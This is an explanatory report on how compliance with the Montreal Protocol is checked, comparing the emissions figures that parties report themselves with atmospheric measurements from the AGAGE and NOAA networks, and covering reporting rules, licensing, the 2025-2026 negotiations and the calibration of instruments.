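# Atmospheric Monitoring and Self-Reported Data as Checks on Compliance with the Ozone Treaty

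## What the ozone treaty limits and the two ways of checking it

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, a 1987 treaty, limits how much of certain industrial gases countries may produce and consume. It entered into force in January 1989 and has 198 parties, including nearly every country in the world and the European Union. The Protocol added binding cuts to an earlier agreement, the Vienna Convention of 1985, which had committed governments only to cooperate on monitoring and research (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 2025).

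Governments judge compliance with those cuts mainly by figures that each party reports about itself. Most of the gases eventually reach the air, where scientists working outside the treaty's institutions measure them and infer how much the world has emitted. These estimates do not always agree with the parties' reports.

### The gases

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly ten kilometres up, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer and cataracts. In the early 1970s scientists warned that a family of manufactured gases could destroy some of this ozone.

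Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, contain only chlorine, fluorine and carbon. According to *What emissions from human activities lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), manufacturers once used them in almost all refrigeration and air conditioning, and also to blow foam, propel sprays and clean metal and electronic parts. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees the chlorine that destroys ozone. Carbon tetrachloride, an old industrial solvent, does similar damage. Factories also use it as the raw material for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most abundant CFCs.

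Hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs, were the first substitutes. Their molecules contain hydrogen, which makes them easier to break down in the lower atmosphere, so less of their chlorine gets as far as the ozone layer. The commonest, HCFC-22, has cooled homes since the 1940s. After them came the hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone at all. They are strong greenhouse gases, however, and they spread because the treaty was closing off the alternatives, which is why the parties later brought them under the same treaty. (The Protocol also covers halons, the bromine gases of fire extinguishers, and a few other substances that matter less here.)

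A gas's ozone depletion potential (ODP) compares the amount of ozone it destroys with the amount the same mass of CFC-11 destroys. Its global warming potential (GWP) compares its warming effect over 100 years with that of the same mass of carbon dioxide. The figures below come from NOAA, which bases its emission ranges on measurements of the air.

| Gas | Main use or origin | Atmospheric lifetime (years) | Global emissions in 2020 (thousand tonnes) | ODP | GWP |
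|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Insulating foam | 52 | 36–58 | 1 | 6,410 |
| CFC-12 | Refrigeration, sprays | 102 | 3–48 | 0.75 | 12,500 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Solvent, raw material | 30 | 27–60 | 0.87 | 2,150 |
| HCFC-22 | Air conditioning | 12 | 284–403 | 0.038 | 1,910 |
| HFC-134a | Refrigeration | 14 | 216–275 | 0 | 1,470 |
| HFC-23 | By-product of making HCFC-22 | 228 | 16–18 | 0 | 14,700 |

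Unlike the others, HFC-23 is mostly an unintended by-product of making HCFC-22. A year's emissions are small in tonnage, but HFC-23's warming potential is so high that they warm the climate about as much as 250 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### The dates

The Protocol gives developing countries later deadlines than developed ones. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* schedule requires CFC production and consumption to reach zero by 1 January 1996 in developed countries and by 1 January 2010 in developing ones. Its *Annex B* schedule sets the same dates for carbon tetrachloride. The parties can exempt uses they consider essential, and for some years they let manufacturers keep making small amounts of CFCs for asthma inhalers. Apart from such exemptions, a country that made any CFC-11 for foam after 2009 was in breach.

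The ozone treaty phases out HCFCs. Developed countries reached zero in 2020, apart from an allowance of 0.5 per cent of baseline until 2030, chiefly for servicing old equipment. Developing countries have had to keep their consumption at least 67.5 per cent below baseline since 2025 and must reach zero in 2030, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C* schedule. After that, they are allowed an average of 2.5 per cent of baseline a year until 2040 to service refrigerators and air conditioners that already exist in 2030.

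In Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016, the parties agreed to reduce HFCs rather than eliminate them. The Kigali Amendment has been in force since 2019. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F* schedule, developed countries must be 85 per cent below their baseline by 2036. Most developing countries froze their HFCs in 2024 and must cut them by 80 per cent by 2045. Ten others, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, must freeze theirs in 2028 and cut them by 85 per cent by 2047. These limits bind only countries that ratify the amendment, which 169 parties had done by November 2025.

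Whether the treaty bans a chemical or only requires a reduction affects what outside observers can conclude from new production. After 2010, even one newly made tonne of CFC-11 for foam was evidence of a violation, but a new tonne of HFC-134a is not, because every country may still make some.

### One kilogram, from factory to air

Article 1 of the ozone treaty, as the Ozone Secretariat publishes it, defines production as the amount produced, minus the amount destroyed by approved technologies, minus the amount "entirely used as feedstock in the manufacture of other chemicals". A feedstock is a substance used up in making another. For example, suppose a chemical plant turned carbon tetrachloride into one kilogram of CFC-11 in 1985. Under today's rules, the plant's government would have counted the kilogram of CFC-11 as production, but not the carbon tetrachloride.

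The treaty's second quantity, consumption, is production plus imports minus exports. If the plant sells the kilogram abroad, the exporting country's consumption falls by a kilogram and the importing country's rises by a kilogram, whether or not anyone has used the gas. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of a gas, turns 30 into other chemicals, destroys 10, imports 20 and exports 50. Its production is 60 tonnes and its consumption is 30, even if all 30 are still in a warehouse.

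The buyer, an insulation maker, mixes the CFC-11 into liquid plastic, where the gas expands and fills the foam with bubbles. Some of the gas escapes in the factory. The rest stays in the bubbles, and the treaty no longer counts it, because Article 1 excludes gas inside a manufactured product. If someone exports the foam panel, or a refrigerator with gas in its pipes, neither country includes that gas in its trade figures.

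The panel goes into a wall and leaks gas slowly for decades, perhaps until a demolition crew breaks it up. Specialists call the gas held in foam, equipment and stockpiles the bank. Once gas escapes, winds mix it through the global atmosphere within a year or two. The gas has a lifetime of 52 years, which means that about 63 per cent of any quantity released is gone after that time. If the whole kilogram had escaped in 1985, about 370 grams would still be in the air in 2037.

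The treaty's limits apply when a gas is produced or crosses a border, but atmospheric instruments detect the gas only after it leaks, which may be the same week or forty years later. The Protocol does not forbid leaks, except that the Kigali Amendment obliges parties to destroy the HFC-23 their plants generate, as far as practicable. The delay partly explains why the chlorine entering the stratosphere in 2020 was only 11 per cent below its 1993 peak, by NOAA's figures, although the Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Old banks were still leaking, long-lived gases were still in the air, HCFCs had replaced some of the CFCs, and about a sixth of the chlorine came from natural sources that no treaty can control.

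### Who does the checking

The first check is reporting by governments. Companies tell their national authorities what they have made, imported and exported, and each party sends annual totals to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's small permanent staff in Nairobi, which is part of the United Nations Environment Programme. Nearly all parties report, and the Secretariat counted 197 that had done so for 2024. The totals can still be inaccurate, because they depend on what each government knows and chooses to report.

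Two scientific networks do most of the atmospheric monitoring: one run by NOAA, and the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), a collaboration of research groups in several countries. Both continually measure the gases at remote sites around the world (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*). The networks are not part of the treaty's institutions, and they can sample air that has left a suspected country without that country's permission.

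The treaty's own bodies decide what happens to the results. The Meeting of the Parties, the annual conference of all members, makes the decisions. The ten-party Implementation Committee examines possible cases of non-compliance and recommends a response to the Meeting. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises on who in industry uses which gas, how much leaks and what could replace it. The Scientific Assessment Panel advises on the atmosphere and publishes a large assessment every four years. The executive summary of the latest assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's page for the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' extra costs of complying, which gives them a reason to stay in good standing. The parties agreed on US$695 million for the fund for 2027–2029.

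### Two estimates of the same emissions

Countries report production and trade, but air measurements detect gas that has escaped, so analysts have to convert both into emissions to compare them.

A bottom-up estimate starts from reported data. In a simplified example, foam makers buy 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, 10 per cent of it escapes during manufacture, and the finished foam loses 2 per cent of its remaining gas each year. Estimated emissions are then 100 tonnes at the start and 18 tonnes in the following year, with 491 tonnes still in the foam after thirty years. Experts repeat this calculation for each product and year and add up the results. The weak point is the leakage rate. Raising it from 2 to 3 per cent increases the following year's estimate from 18 to 27 tonnes, even though the reported data are the same.

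Scientists make a top-down estimate of a gas's emissions from how much of it the atmosphere holds, how that amount is changing and how fast natural processes remove it. The estimate doesn't rely on honest reporting, but it does depend on the gas's lifetime in the atmosphere, which nobody knows exactly. On its own, it gives only a global total, not emissions by country.

Cheating is sometimes the reason the top-down figure is well above the bottom-up one, but other causes can produce the same gap.

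One reason the two estimates can differ is error in either of them. The range for CFC-12 in the table above, 3,000 to 48,000 tonnes a year, is wide enough to hide substantial undeclared production or to suggest some where there is none. Another reason is that bottom-up estimates can leave out by-products and the feedstock that plants lose through valves and vents. Such estimates will be too low even if every party has reported exactly what the rules require. In *World Ozone Day 2026*, the International Ozone Commission (2026) recalled that the previous Scientific Assessment, in 2022, found HFCs, HCFCs and some feedstock CFCs escaping in larger amounts than expected. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the two expert panels put the gap for HFC-23 at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year in 2025 and could not account for it.

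Delayed release is the hardest explanation to rule out, because banks are large and their size is uncertain. Scientists who studied CFC-11 wrote in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* that old foam should have been the only remaining source of the gas after the ban, and that its leakage should have gradually declined. Chipperfield and colleagues cite one estimate that the world's CFC-11 bank held up to 1,475,000 tonnes in 2018, and another of 900,000 to 2,300,000 tonnes. If a bank of 1,475,000 tonnes leaked one percentage point faster than experts assumed, emissions would be almost 15,000 tonnes a year higher. That is more than the unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes that scientists announced in 2018, so the size of the rise alone could not rule out faster leakage. The rise was later traced, using other evidence, largely to new, undeclared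 production in eastern China.

The causes of emissions also overlap, because builders put foam blown with illegal CFC-11 into walls like any other foam, and it leaks for just as long. Some of the CFC-11 that a factory makes in secret therefore reaches the air years after the factory has shut.

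## How countries report production and consumption

Article 7 of the Protocol requires each party to report its figures for a calendar year by 30 September of the following year. Gas produced in January 2024 might therefore not appear in the treaty's records until September 2025.

### From the factory and the customs office to the published table

Most governments leave the reporting to a national ozone unit, a small office usually in the environment ministry. Producers tell the unit how much of each gas they made, how much was used to make other chemicals and how much they destroyed. Importers and exporters declare their shipments, and customs officers keep a separate record of what crossed the border. If the declarations and customs records differ, the unit has to work out why before it sends the national total to the Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi.

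The return has a questionnaire, where the government states what activities took place in the country, and six forms covering imports, exports, production, destruction, trade with non-parties and HFC-23 emissions. Most countries make none of these gases and need little more than the import form. The parties revised the production and HFC-23 forms in 2024, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12*.

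Mixtures make customs figures harder to get right. R-410A, a common air-conditioning refrigerant, is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125, so ten tonnes of it should be recorded as five tonnes of each. An official who doesn't know the composition, or who copies the wrong code from an invoice, will record the wrong substances or amounts. Blank entries are also ambiguous, because they may mean that no trade took place or that nobody checked. The Ozone Secretariat's rules on data include a 2018 decision by the parties on how to report zeros.

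The Secretariat's staff can check whether a return is complete, whether its arithmetic is correct, how the figures compare with earlier years and whether they exceed the party's limits. They can write to a government about anything odd, and they refer possible breaches to the Implementation Committee. They cannot inspect a factory or audit a company's books. The Committee may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it.

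The Secretariat then publishes totals for groups of similar gases. CFC-11 and CFC-12 are in a group with three other CFCs, so the public table has one number for all five, while air samples give a separate figure for each.

### The arithmetic

For each gas, the treaty's definitions come down to two sums:

Production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

Consumption = production + imports − exports

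In November 2026 the parties added the steam plasma arc to the approved destruction technologies, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Since 1993, a party calculating its consumption has been allowed to subtract exports only if they go to another party. This rule was in the original 1987 version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*.

Under the current version of Article 3, a party multiplies the tonnage of each gas by its ozone depletion potential and adds up the results within each group. The treaty's limits apply to these weighted totals. For HFCs the weight is the global warming potential, and the result is in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Ten tonnes of R-410A, which is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125 by weight, count as 5 × 675 plus 5 × 3,500, or 20,875 tonnes.

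The weights come from the treaty's annexes, which are not updated every time scientists revise their estimates. HCFC-22 has a weight of 0.055 in the annexes, although NOAA now puts its ozone depletion potential at 0.038.

Suppose a country makes HCFC-22 and imports a little HCFC-141b, a gas for blowing foam. Its return for one year might look like this:

| | HCFC-22 | HCFC-141b |
|---|---|---|
| Made (tonnes) | 10,000 | 0 |
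| Used as feedstock | 6,000 | 0 |
| Destroyed | 200 | 0 |
| **Production** | **3,800** | **0** |
| Imports | 300 | 100 |
| Exports | 2,500 | 0 |
| **Consumption** | **1,600** | **100** |
| Treaty weight | 0.055 | 0.11 |
| Weighted production | 209 | 0 |
| Weighted consumption | 88 | 11 |

The country's production of HCFCs is 209 weighted tonnes and its consumption is 99. Because only the total matters, it could give up the 100 tonnes of HCFC-141b and use 200 more tonnes of HCFC-22 without changing its standing under the treaty.

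Consumption can also be negative. Suppose the plant closes at the end of the year with 500 tonnes of HCFC-22 still in its tanks, and the owner exports them the following year. If the country makes and imports no HCFCs in that second year, its consumption is 0 + 0 − 500, or −500 tonnes (−27.5 after weighting). The 500 tonnes counted as consumption in the year the plant made them, although they never left the tanks that year, and the export cancels that entry. Destruction can have the same effect. If a country destroys 40 tonnes of CFCs from old refrigerators and makes, imports and exports none, its production and consumption are both −40 tonnes.

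One country's export is another's import, so worldwide consumption should equal worldwide production. If the two totals differ, some shipments were recorded by only one of the two countries involved or were at sea on 31 December. But the totals can match even if an undeclared factory is running at full capacity.

In the example, the deduction for feedstock is larger than the rest of the plant's output. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024), an essay on ways to strengthen the treaty, puts the reported feedstock use of ozone-depleting substances at about 1.5 million tonnes in 2020, nearly half of it HCFC-22. Governments must report these amounts, but the treaty does not limit them. If dealers diverted one per cent to uses that the treaty controls, 15,000 tonnes would be missing from the production figures.

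Honest governments can also classify the same chemistry differently. HFC-23 is a raw material for halon 1301, which manufacturers use to make the insecticide fipronil. In one party's returns for 2023, the amount of HFC-23 produced as feedstock roughly matches the amount of halon 1301 used as feedstock, as one would expect. Another party reported making a significant amount of halon 1301 but did not report making or importing any HFC-23 for feedstock. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), the second party may use a different process, or it may regard the HFC-23 as an intermediate step that does not need to be reported.

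### The special rule for HFC-23

Production figures would miss most HFC-23, because plants destroy or release most of this by-product. The Kigali Amendment therefore added Article 7, paragraph 3 ter, which requires parties to report annual HFC-23 emissions from each facility. This is the treaty's only requirement to report emissions.

Parties do not have to report how much HFC-23 their plants generated before any destruction. Some report it voluntarily, but the Secretariat publishes only the combined total, although it publishes emissions for each party. So when a country with several large plants reports almost no emissions, readers cannot tell from the public data how much HFC-23 those plants had to destroy to keep emissions that low.

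The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel found that parties describe their methods too briefly for anyone to be confident that they all count the same things. Average emissions per HCFC-22 plant vary widely between parties, and the Panel could not fully explain why. The same governments' reports under the UN climate convention are not a reliable cross-check, because some leave out the HFC-23 that plants destroy or collect for feedstock.

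### Complete returns and accurate ones

By 31 October 2025, a month after the deadline, 194 of the 198 parties had reported their data for 2024. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the four that had not were Armenia, Comoros, Iceland, and São Tomé and Príncipe. By the Secretariat's later count, all but one party had reported. Failing to report breaches the treaty, regardless of how much of the gases a country produced or consumed.

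Only parties to the Kigali Amendment must report their production and consumption of HFCs. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) put their number at 176 in November 2026, which means 22 parties to the Montreal Protocol had not joined the amendment.

A reporting rate of 98 per cent shows that governments are willing to submit data, but it is weak evidence that the data are accurate. A government that doesn't know about a secret factory can submit an inaccurate report on time and in good faith. The undeclared CFC-11 production in eastern China, for example, would not have lowered the reporting rate.

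In its report on HFC-23, the Panel treats the returns for 2023 and 2024 as complete in the sense that late ratifications no longer leave gaps in them. It also asks whether they cover every source, given the unexplained discrepancy between known sources and the air measurements.

The limits also depend on self-reported data. A country's HFC limit is a percentage of its baseline, which comes largely from its own reports for earlier years. In November 2025 the parties let eleven countries, among them Brazil, Nigeria and Vanuatu, revise their baselines. They invited Mali, which was in breach of its HFC obligations, to submit either a request for such a revision or a plan for returning to compliance. A country that must stay at or below a baseline of 100 is in breach if it reports consumption of 110, but if it shows that the baseline should have been 115, it is in compliance without any change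 in consumption. Such a correction may be justified, particularly where the old records were poor, but a later investigator has to know about it to interpret the figures correctly.

Despite those reservations, the returns are the best available evidence of how much gas countries intend to use. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets.

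### Licences, trade records and paid verification

The parties agreed in 1997 to license imports and exports of ozone-depleting substances, and the Kigali Amendment extended this requirement to HFCs. An importer applies to the government for a licence before shipping the gas, often for a share of a national quota, and customs officers compare the cargo with the licence. The national ozone unit can then add up the licences and check the total against what importers say they brought in.

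Smugglers get around this by labelling a cylinder as a different gas, which an officer without a testing kit is unlikely to notice. National licensing systems also do not always cover free trade zones or cargoes that pass through one country on the way to another. Some governments have been slow to set up a licensing system or confirm that they have one. In November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the parties urged Djibouti and San Marino to provide information on theirs.

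Officials can also compare a country's reports with those of its trading partners. Exporting countries name the destination of each gas, and the Secretariat can pass the combined figures to the importing country. Importing countries may name the source, but do not have to. If one country reports exporting 500 tonnes of HCFC-22 to a neighbour that reports importing 380, some of the missing 120 tonnes may have arrived after the reporting year ended, gone on to a third country from a free port, been entered under the wrong customs code, or been smuggled. Officials can use the discrepancy to decide what to investigate, but cannot determine its cause from the figures alone. They also cannot detect a false label this way if both countries recorded it.

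Licences and trade records are no use against gas that never crosses a border. Foam makers in China used the illegal CFC-11, which others had made in the same country.

The Multilateral Fund usually pays for a developing country's phase-out in instalments, under an agreement that sets yearly consumption limits. Before releasing the next instalment, the Fund's Executive Committee normally requires an independent verifier to check licences, customs entries and importers' records and confirm that the country stayed within those limits. Verification is a regular enough expense that the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel included it in its estimates of the Fund's needs for 2027–2029, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026).

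A verifier can discover that customs recorded 62 tonnes against a licence for 50, but gas that was never documented is much harder to find. For countries that consume very little, the Fund has relied on checking a sample each year. Rich countries receive no money from the Fund, so the arrangement does not cover them. A government that wants its next payment has a reason to keep good records, but also a reason not to search too hard for an excess.

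Countries that receive support also report data to the Fund. Argentina, China, India, Mexico and North Korea, for example, send it their HFC-23 emissions, and the Panel found these figures consistent with the ones in their Article 7 reports. Comparing the two sets can catch copying errors, but their consistency is weak evidence of accuracy because the same governments supplied both.

### The talks of 2025 and 2026

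*More to offer from the Montreal protocol* reports that a 2023 workshop identified stronger reporting, working licensing systems and third-party verification of importers and exporters as ways to improve compliance. The parties have since struggled to agree on any of them.

When the parties met in November 2025, several delegates objected to the growing burden of reporting and to any link between licensing systems and compliance. The parties postponed the subject until July 2026. Sponsors of a separate proposal on feedstock stressed that countries would provide the extra information voluntarily, and cited findings that feedstock emissions were higher than experts had assumed. Some delegations still considered the proposal a burden, and one questioned its purpose because the treaty does not count feedstock as production. Negotiators deleted the paragraphs that invited parties to provide emissions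 data for individual processes, but still could not agree on the rest.

Parties considered two rival drafts in Bangkok in July 2026. The African Group wanted the Secretariat to report on tools for tracking controlled substances, draw up standard procedures for detecting and handling illegal trade, and look into open-source licensing software that countries could connect to their customs systems. It also wanted the Multilateral Fund to assess what training developing countries needed. Canada, Australia, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland focused on closing loopholes. They proposed encouraging parties to license goods in transit, track trade in free zones, automate the verification of imports and exports, and have customs officers and ozone units share data. They also proposed asking the Secretariat to tell all parties which of them had missed the 30 September deadline.

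The drafts had more in common than the dispute over them might suggest. Both, for example, called for a checklist of the core features of a licensing system, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026). But Bangladesh, China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and others insisted that any new measures, including on reporting, remain voluntary and take account of conditions in developing countries. India said that publicly naming non-compliant countries could be seen as punitive.

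India's objection fits poorly with existing practice, since the parties already name late reporters in a decision every year, as they did with Armenia and the other three. The draft would mostly have brought the naming forward by a few weeks. The complaint about the burden is stronger. An island state that imports a few tonnes of refrigerant needs a licensing system, trained customs officers and someone to fill in the forms, and these costs do not shrink in proportion to the tonnage. Cuba made a similar point about fixed costs at the same meeting, in the talks on money for the Fund. Judging by the African draft, many poorer countries would accept stronger controls if software and training came with them. Argentina worried instead that countries would have to change licensing systems that had worked for years.

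Delegates in Bangkok also discussed reconciling import and export data, and reducing paperwork by merging reports to the Fund with those under Article 7. They went through Canada's draft paragraph by paragraph but were reluctant to combine it with the African draft, and sent both to the Meeting of the Parties in Kigali that November. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties there failed to agree even on additional tools for voluntary use. They will discuss the matter again in 2027, too late to change the returns for 2026, which are due in September 2027.

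## How the gases are measured in the air

James Lovelock, a British scientist, measured CFC-11 in the air at Adrigole, on Ireland's west coast, in the summers of 1970 and 1971. He used a detector he had invented, which was very sensitive to gases containing chlorine. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, these were the first measurements of the gas in the atmosphere. Chemists did not publish their warning about CFCs and ozone until 1974.

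### From one detector to two networks

Regular measurements began in late 1976, when CSIRO, Australia's national research organisation, started analysing air four times a day at Cape Grim, a headland in Tasmania. In 1977 NOAA began collecting weekly air samples in sealed flasks at five sites from Alaska to the South Pole. The Atmospheric Lifetime Experiment (ALE) followed in 1978 with automated instruments in Ireland, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania, and added a station in Oregon in 1979.

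*History of chemically and radiatively important atmospheric gases* (Prinn, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) describes how that experiment grew into today's AGAGE network. ALE's scientists compared the amounts they measured with the emissions that industry reported to find out how long manufactured gases last in the air. Today scientists mostly reverse the calculation, assuming a lifetime to work out the emissions. If errors in old industry figures distorted that lifetime, they can therefore affect a check on newer figures.

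ALE measured five gases four times a day. Its successor, the Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (GAGE), ran from 1982 to 1992 and measured eight gases twelve times a day. The additions included CFC-113, the third of the major CFCs. AGAGE replaced GAGE in 1993 and took measurements 36 times a day, with better precision.

In the late 1990s, AGAGE began to install mass spectrometers at its stations. Lovelock's type of detector hardly responds to HFCs, because they contain no chlorine. The mass spectrometers allowed AGAGE to measure more than 50 gases, including HFCs. When the parties added HFCs to the treaty in 2016, the network had been measuring some of them for well over a decade.

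In 2018 AGAGE had ten main stations using the same type of mass spectrometer, and three affiliated stations in Japan and Italy. The main stations included newer ones in South Korea, China and Rwanda. NOAA's global network measures the gases hourly with instruments at five sites and collects air samples in flasks weekly at twelve. NOAA also collects flasks daily from 19 tall towers in the United States, and every two to four weeks from aircraft.

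### One sample of air

Mace Head, on the Irish coast, took over from Adrigole in 1987. A pump there draws air through a tube from an inlet 25 metres above sea level. The pump and tubing must not contain materials that give off the gases being measured. Two litres of air contain less than three billionths of a gram of CFC-11, so even a tiny leak would swamp the measurement.

One of the station's instruments dries the air and injects it straight into a gas chromatograph, where a stream of carrier gas pushes the sample through a long, narrow tube. Some gases cling to the material inside the tube more than others, so each comes out at a different time. The gases then pass through an electron-capture detector, the type Lovelock invented, in which a weak radioactive source maintains a small current of free electrons. CFC molecules capture some of the electrons, and the change in current shows how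 much of the gas is passing. Many other molecules also capture electrons, so the operators can identify a gas only by when it arrives.

Each run takes 20 minutes. The instrument alternates between outside air and gas from a reference tank, so it measures the air 36 times a day.

Most of the rarer gases need to be concentrated first. AGAGE's main instrument, the Medusa, passes two litres of air through a trap cooled to about −165°C, which holds the gases of interest while most of the nitrogen and oxygen flows through. The Medusa then warms the trap gently to drive off more of the unwanted gases and transfers the remaining sample to a second, smaller trap. Heating the second trap releases the sample into the chromatograph in one short burst. An earlier version cooled its trap only to −50°C, which is too warm to hold the most volatile gases.

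At the end of the tube, a mass spectrometer breaks the molecules into electrically charged fragments and sorts them by mass. The masses help to identify each gas, even when two gases leave the tube at almost the same time. But the standard model cannot separate fragments whose masses round to the same whole number. Laboratories in Switzerland and California have been working on a version that can.

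To convert the signal into an amount, operators must compare it with the signal from a reference tank that contains a known amount of the gas. If the tank contains 230 parts per trillion (ppt) of CFC-11 and the outside air gives a signal 1 per cent larger, the air contains about 232.3 ppt. One part per trillion is one molecule of the gas in every million million molecules of air. Scientists call this share the mole fraction, but this report calls it the concentration.

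AGAGE also calculates its precision from the scatter in repeated measurements of the same tank. The table gives typical values from Prinn and colleagues, with the percentages converted to ppt.

| Gas | Global average in 2016 (ppt) | Typical precision (%) | Typical precision (ppt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 516 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| HCFC-22 | 237 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| CFC-11 | 230 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| HFC-134a | 89.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
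| Carbon tetrachloride | 79.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| HFC-23 | 28.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| CFC-13 | 3.28 | 2 | 0.07 |
| HFC-236fa | 0.15 | 10 | 0.015 |

Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2 ppt a year. A single reading was precise to 0.5 ppt, barely enough to detect three months of that decline. But a station takes more than 1,000 readings a month, and if their errors are random and independent, the error in the monthly average is less than 0.02 ppt. The weather, which brings cleaner or dirtier air to the station, then matters more than instrument noise. Averaging does not correct for a reference tank labeled with the wrong concentration, because that error shifts every reading in the same direction.

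### Instruments on site and flasks in the post

If a plume of polluted air takes twelve hours to pass a station, an instrument that measures the air 36 times a day will record it 18 times. A flask filled once a week at a random moment has a one in fourteen chance of catching it. In practice the chance is usually lower, because the people who fill the flasks generally try to avoid local pollution.

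Scientists who collect air in flasks avoid polluted air because they want samples that represent a large part of the globe. Weekly flasks are enough for this, since the concentrations of long-lived gases change slowly once they have mixed. To find out where emissions come from, scientists also need to measure the polluted plumes. AGAGE's software marks each reading as background or pollution by comparing it with the readings from the surrounding four months. At Mace Head, pollution from Europe contained smaller pulses of the regulated gases in 2016 than in 2004, and larger pulses of some unregulated ones.

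Flask sampling costs less than on-site measurement and can cover more places. An on-site instrument needs a permanent building, a deep-cooling system, carrier gas, reference tanks and someone nearby who can repair it. A flask site needs little more than a pump, an operator and a way to send the flask to the laboratory. One instrument can then analyse samples from many places, so differences between sites cannot be due to differences between instruments. Chipperfield and colleagues note that flasks may give less detail about any one site but can cover a wider area per instrument. NOAA's daily tower samples are a compromise between the two methods and are frequent enough for scientists to map emissions across the United States.

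Flasks also have to be shipped to a laboratory, so a fault at a remote site may go unnoticed until they arrive. AGAGE's operators can see readings from most of their stations online in real time.

### Calibration, and why two scales are better than one

Every measurement depends on a reference tank, which in turn depends on an earlier one. For AGAGE, the chain starts at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. For most gases, chemists there add a weighed quantity of the pure gas to artificial air that contains none of it. A set of these mixtures defines a calibration scale. Scripps completed seven rounds of this work between 1993 and 2016, and had its own scales for 42 gases by 2018.

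The weighed mixtures are too valuable for daily use, so Scripps uses them to calibrate tanks of real air that stay in the laboratory, then uses those tanks to calibrate the ones it sends to the stations. When a station tank comes back, Scripps measures it again to see whether its contents have changed. AGAGE also keeps the raw output of its instruments, so if the chemists improve a calibration scale, they can recalculate every old reading.

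The weighed mixtures agree to within 0.1 per cent for the most abundant gases and about 2 per cent for the rarest. AGAGE estimates that impurities and other systematic errors could add another 0.3 to 2 per cent to the uncertainty. For CFC-11, even 0.3 per cent is about 0.7 ppt, so scientists know how its concentration is changing better than they know the concentration itself.

NOAA prepares its own standards. The networks compare their scales by exchanging tanks, running instruments side by side in American Samoa and filling NOAA flasks at six AGAGE stations. Prinn and colleagues found that NOAA's figures for CFC-11 were on average 0.07 per cent lower than AGAGE's, although the difference varied by about 1 per cent over the years. NOAA's figures were 0.4 per cent lower for CFC-12, 0.3 per cent lower for HCFC-22 and 2.6 per cent lower for HCFC-142b, a gas used to blow foam. Chipperfield and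 colleagues put the gap for CFC-11 at about 1 ppt, or 0.5 per cent, since 2000.

A steady difference between the two networks does little harm, because both still measure nearly the same rate of rise or fall in a gas, but a changing difference makes their trends disagree. For carbon tetrachloride, NOAA's figures were 3.5 to 4 per cent higher than AGAGE's in the late 1990s but only about 1.5 per cent higher in 2013–2017. At the concentrations of those years, the networks therefore differed by roughly 0.1 ppt a year on how fast the gas was declining, and at least one must have been wrong. Chipperfield and colleagues also report that the networks do not consistently agree on year-to-year changes in carbon tetrachloride emissions.

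AGAGE opposes having one central laboratory set a single scale for everyone, though some researchers would prefer this because it would make data easier to combine. If that laboratory made a mistake, or its standards slowly changed in their tanks, every station would repeat the error and their results would still agree. With two laboratories, an error at one would make their results disagree, so both would know to look for it, even though they couldn't tell from the disagreement which one was wrong. Keeping separate scales seems worth the inconvenience for a treaty check, because an accused government can fairly ask whether the measurement is wrong.

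The networks are not completely separate, though. AGAGE has used NOAA's scale for a few gases, such as the dry-cleaning solvent tetrachloroethylene, and NOAA has adopted parts of AGAGE's data-processing software. Comparing the networks may not reveal an error in something they share.

### Air kept for later

An instrument normally measures only the gases its operators set it up to find. CSIRO has therefore stored air from Cape Grim since the mid-1970s so that it can be tested for other gases later. Staff wait for clean air from the ocean and freeze it into steel canisters. They aimed to fill four canisters a year until 2013 and have aimed for six a year since.

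CSIRO fills canisters with air at Cape Grim, Tasmania, and decades later chemists can measure gases in them that nobody could detect, or had thought to look for, at the time. They have used this archive to reconstruct the history of HFC-23, the halons and three little-studied CFCs (CFC-13, CFC-114 and CFC-115). If a company releases an unmonitored gas today, the archived air may therefore provide evidence of it later.

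Measuring stored air works only if the gas survives storage unchanged, so it suits stable molecules such as CFCs better than reactive ones. From a few samples of clean air a year, researchers can tell when a gas appeared and how fast it built up, but not which country it came from. The supply is also limited. Researchers have mostly used up an early northern archive, collected in Oregon, and Scripps has had to piece together a replacement from old samples of varying quality.

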